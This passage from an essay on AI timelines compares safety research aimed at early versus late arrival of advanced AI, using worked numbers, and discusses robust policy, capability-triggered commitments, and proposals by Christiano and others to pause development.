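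The table shows how changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result. The square-root row uses a different scale, so its values can be compared only with each other.

| Change to the example | Value of a unit for the early date | Value of a unit for the late date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| The chance of an early date is 5% | 0.005 | 0.0095 |
| Researchers do only 30 units by the late date | 0.020 | 0.027 |
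| A unit invested now becomes 3 by the late date | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Work for the early date is a quarter as effective | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Success rises with the square root of work | 0.032 | 0.040 |

If only one number changes, early work stays ahead as long as the early date has more than a 9% chance, researchers will do more than 40 units by the late date, or early work is more than 40% as effective as late work. The last row is the most worrying, because nobody has measured how quickly the returns to safety research diminish. Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions depended a good deal on the logarithm.

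The table leaves out credibility. People who prepare for a 20% chance of early AI will see the date pass without it four times out of five. Cotton-Barratt worried that people whose work had conveyed confidence in an early date would find it harder to get attention for later ones. He thought they could guard against this, presumably by stating probabilities instead of dates. Fear of looking foolish also discourages people from preparing for early dates, so too few may do so. Toby Ord, who defends very wide distributions, agreed in his interview with Wiblin that work on early dates is more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommends a balanced portfolio.

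### Work that helps at any date

A unit of work that is fully useful whether the date is near or far is worth 0.020 + 0.008, or 0.028, which is more than a unit aimed at either date. It is still the better choice if it is at least 71% as effective as specialised work in each case.

Sarma and colleagues recommend plans that are robust, flexible and adaptive. A robust plan can withstand shocks, a flexible one can serve different objectives as circumstances change, and an adaptive one can be changed after unforeseen developments. They suggest that governments hire technical experts, learn to evaluate AI systems and set up international forums, which are useful whenever advanced AI arrives and should stay useful even if developers replace today's methods. Other policies depend on the date, such as strict near-term safety rules, which make sense only if advanced AI is close, and a wait-and-see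 approach to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to state such assumptions openly and revisit them.

People often argue that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, governments will merely have hired some experts early. Sarma and colleagues point out that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. The harm from overpreparing is real but hard to see. For example, new rules may be affordable for large companies but not for startups, and some research may never be done. They favour measures that would be useful whenever AI arrives, which is sensible but doesn't settle what to do about expensive measures that are useful only if it arrives early.

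A funder can also buy information about the date. If the funder in the example knew the date in advance, she would always choose the work best suited to it, and each unit would be worth 0.028 on average. That is no more than the value of work that is fully useful whether the date is near or far. She should give up at most 29% of her budget for a perfect forecast, and less for a real one.

Information is also worthless if it arrives too late or can't change the decision. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They want evaluators to keep some tests secret and refresh others often, and they want AI companies to track how much of their own research AI has automated. Cotton-Barratt's survey suggests that studying the estimates behind a recommendation may be an easier way to get useful information. Few people had studied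 the estimates he used, and replacing one colleague's with another's could reverse his recommendation.

### Commitments tied to capabilities

Governments and companies can also decide in advance what to do when AI reaches a certain ability. Sarma and colleagues say security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before its release. Policies on jobs can be tied to actual changes in employment and wages. But governments need years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so they would have to start before any jobs disappear.

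Nobody needs to forecast a date to set such a trigger, but the trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of $H^*$, the horizon doubles every $d$ months and the response takes $L$ months. The trigger must be no higher than

$$H_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{H^*}{2^{L/d}}$$

If $H^*$ is one work-year of 2,000 hours, the response takes 18 months and the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger is about 88 hours. If AI-assisted research cuts the doubling time to two months, the trigger falls to about four hours, which the best models passed long ago. Setting a trigger therefore still requires estimates of speed and distance, but for one danger rather than for AGI, which may be easier. A faster response makes errors in those estimates less harmful.

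For some dangers, people have more time. Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, recommended making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to widely available ones. During that time, companies can fix security flaws before most attackers have a model that finds them. The buffer helps much less if the danger comes from the most advanced model itself.

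Sarma and colleagues advise against making responses to AI milestones automatic and would rather use the milestones to prompt a reassessment. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their importance once AI reaches them. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. However, officials can easily postpone a reassessment, so a commitment to decide by a fixed deadline after the milestone would be stronger.

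### Slowing development

Another way to prepare is to delay the date. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The show notes for Doom Debates' *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* mention his caveat about China and his support for chip controls, and link to a report that China rejected the call.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made a more specific proposal in November. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their trained models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and the companies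 could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Christiano also wants companies to wait until they are better at alignment, or making AI do what people intend. The pause would end when these conditions are met, so nobody would have to know how far away AGI is.

A pause on algorithms alone would slow AI but not stop it. On Crox's figures, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, which is a little over half as fast on a logarithmic scale. A target that was one year away would then be about 22 months away.

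Extra time is most valuable if AI arrives early. Suppose that slowing development lets safety researchers do 10 more units of work before then. In the allocation example, this doubles the total work done in the early case but raises it by only a tenth in the late one. Weighted by probability, the gains are 0.14 and 0.08, so most of the gain comes from the early case even though it is less likely. In both cases, people also wait longer for the benefits of AI.

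Competition limits how much time one country or company can gain by itself. If a developer that is six months ahead halves its speed and its rival doesn't, the rival catches up after a year. The leader has then taken a year to make six months' worth of progress, which gives it only six extra months. To gain more, it would need a larger lead, a rival that also slows down, or better protection against theft.

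Some of the safety work may also require more advanced AI. Christiano thinks no single current approach gives better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A long pause would delay their help, but the pause could still be worthwhile if companies used the time to secure their models and improve the checks they use in training.

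Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel's headline quotation from his November debate with Kokotajlo is that if we pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". On this view, a pause would be more useful later, when AI is closer to being dangerous and more people would support pausing. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. If he is right, it could be too late for a pause to help by the time more people understand the stakes.

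### What even a late date requires

Expecting AI to arrive late used to be a good reason not to prepare. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls when it was bold to claim that human-level AI might arrive before 2050. An 8,500-word post from 2016 argued for a more than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Then, Toner writes, one side could reasonably say that people should prepare for AI within a couple of decades, and the other that AI wasn't coming so soon and preparing would waste time. Now many people who expect a long wait mean the 2030s or 2040s, and she thinks the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring.

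Those dates leave institutions little time to prepare. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, 14 years away. If a government needs ten years to pass a law, set up an agency and train its staff, it has to start by 2030 to have even odds of finishing before full automation. An abstract of Toner's essay lists better ways to measure and understand AI, independent verification of its safety, international agreement and more technical expertise in government. All would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in five years or 15, but most would take years to put in place.

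Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in November that society needs a plan that makes sense whether or not an intelligence explosion happens, although they gave different odds of one. They also agreed that if a global treaty is necessary to make superintelligence go well, the United States should stop antagonising China.

Suppose that a measure would prevent harm worth $B$ times its cost if an explosion happens. At Erdil's 20%, the measure is worthwhile if $B$ is more than 5. At 50%, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, $B$ only has to be more than 2. Both should therefore support any measure with $B$ above 5, which may include much of the basic preparation that Toner and Sarma and colleagues recommend. Their different odds matter only for measures with a smaller return. A pause could be one of these, but nobody has good estimates of its costs or benefits. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree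 about how well advanced AI would treat people, so they would probably choose different values of $B$ even if they agreed on the date.
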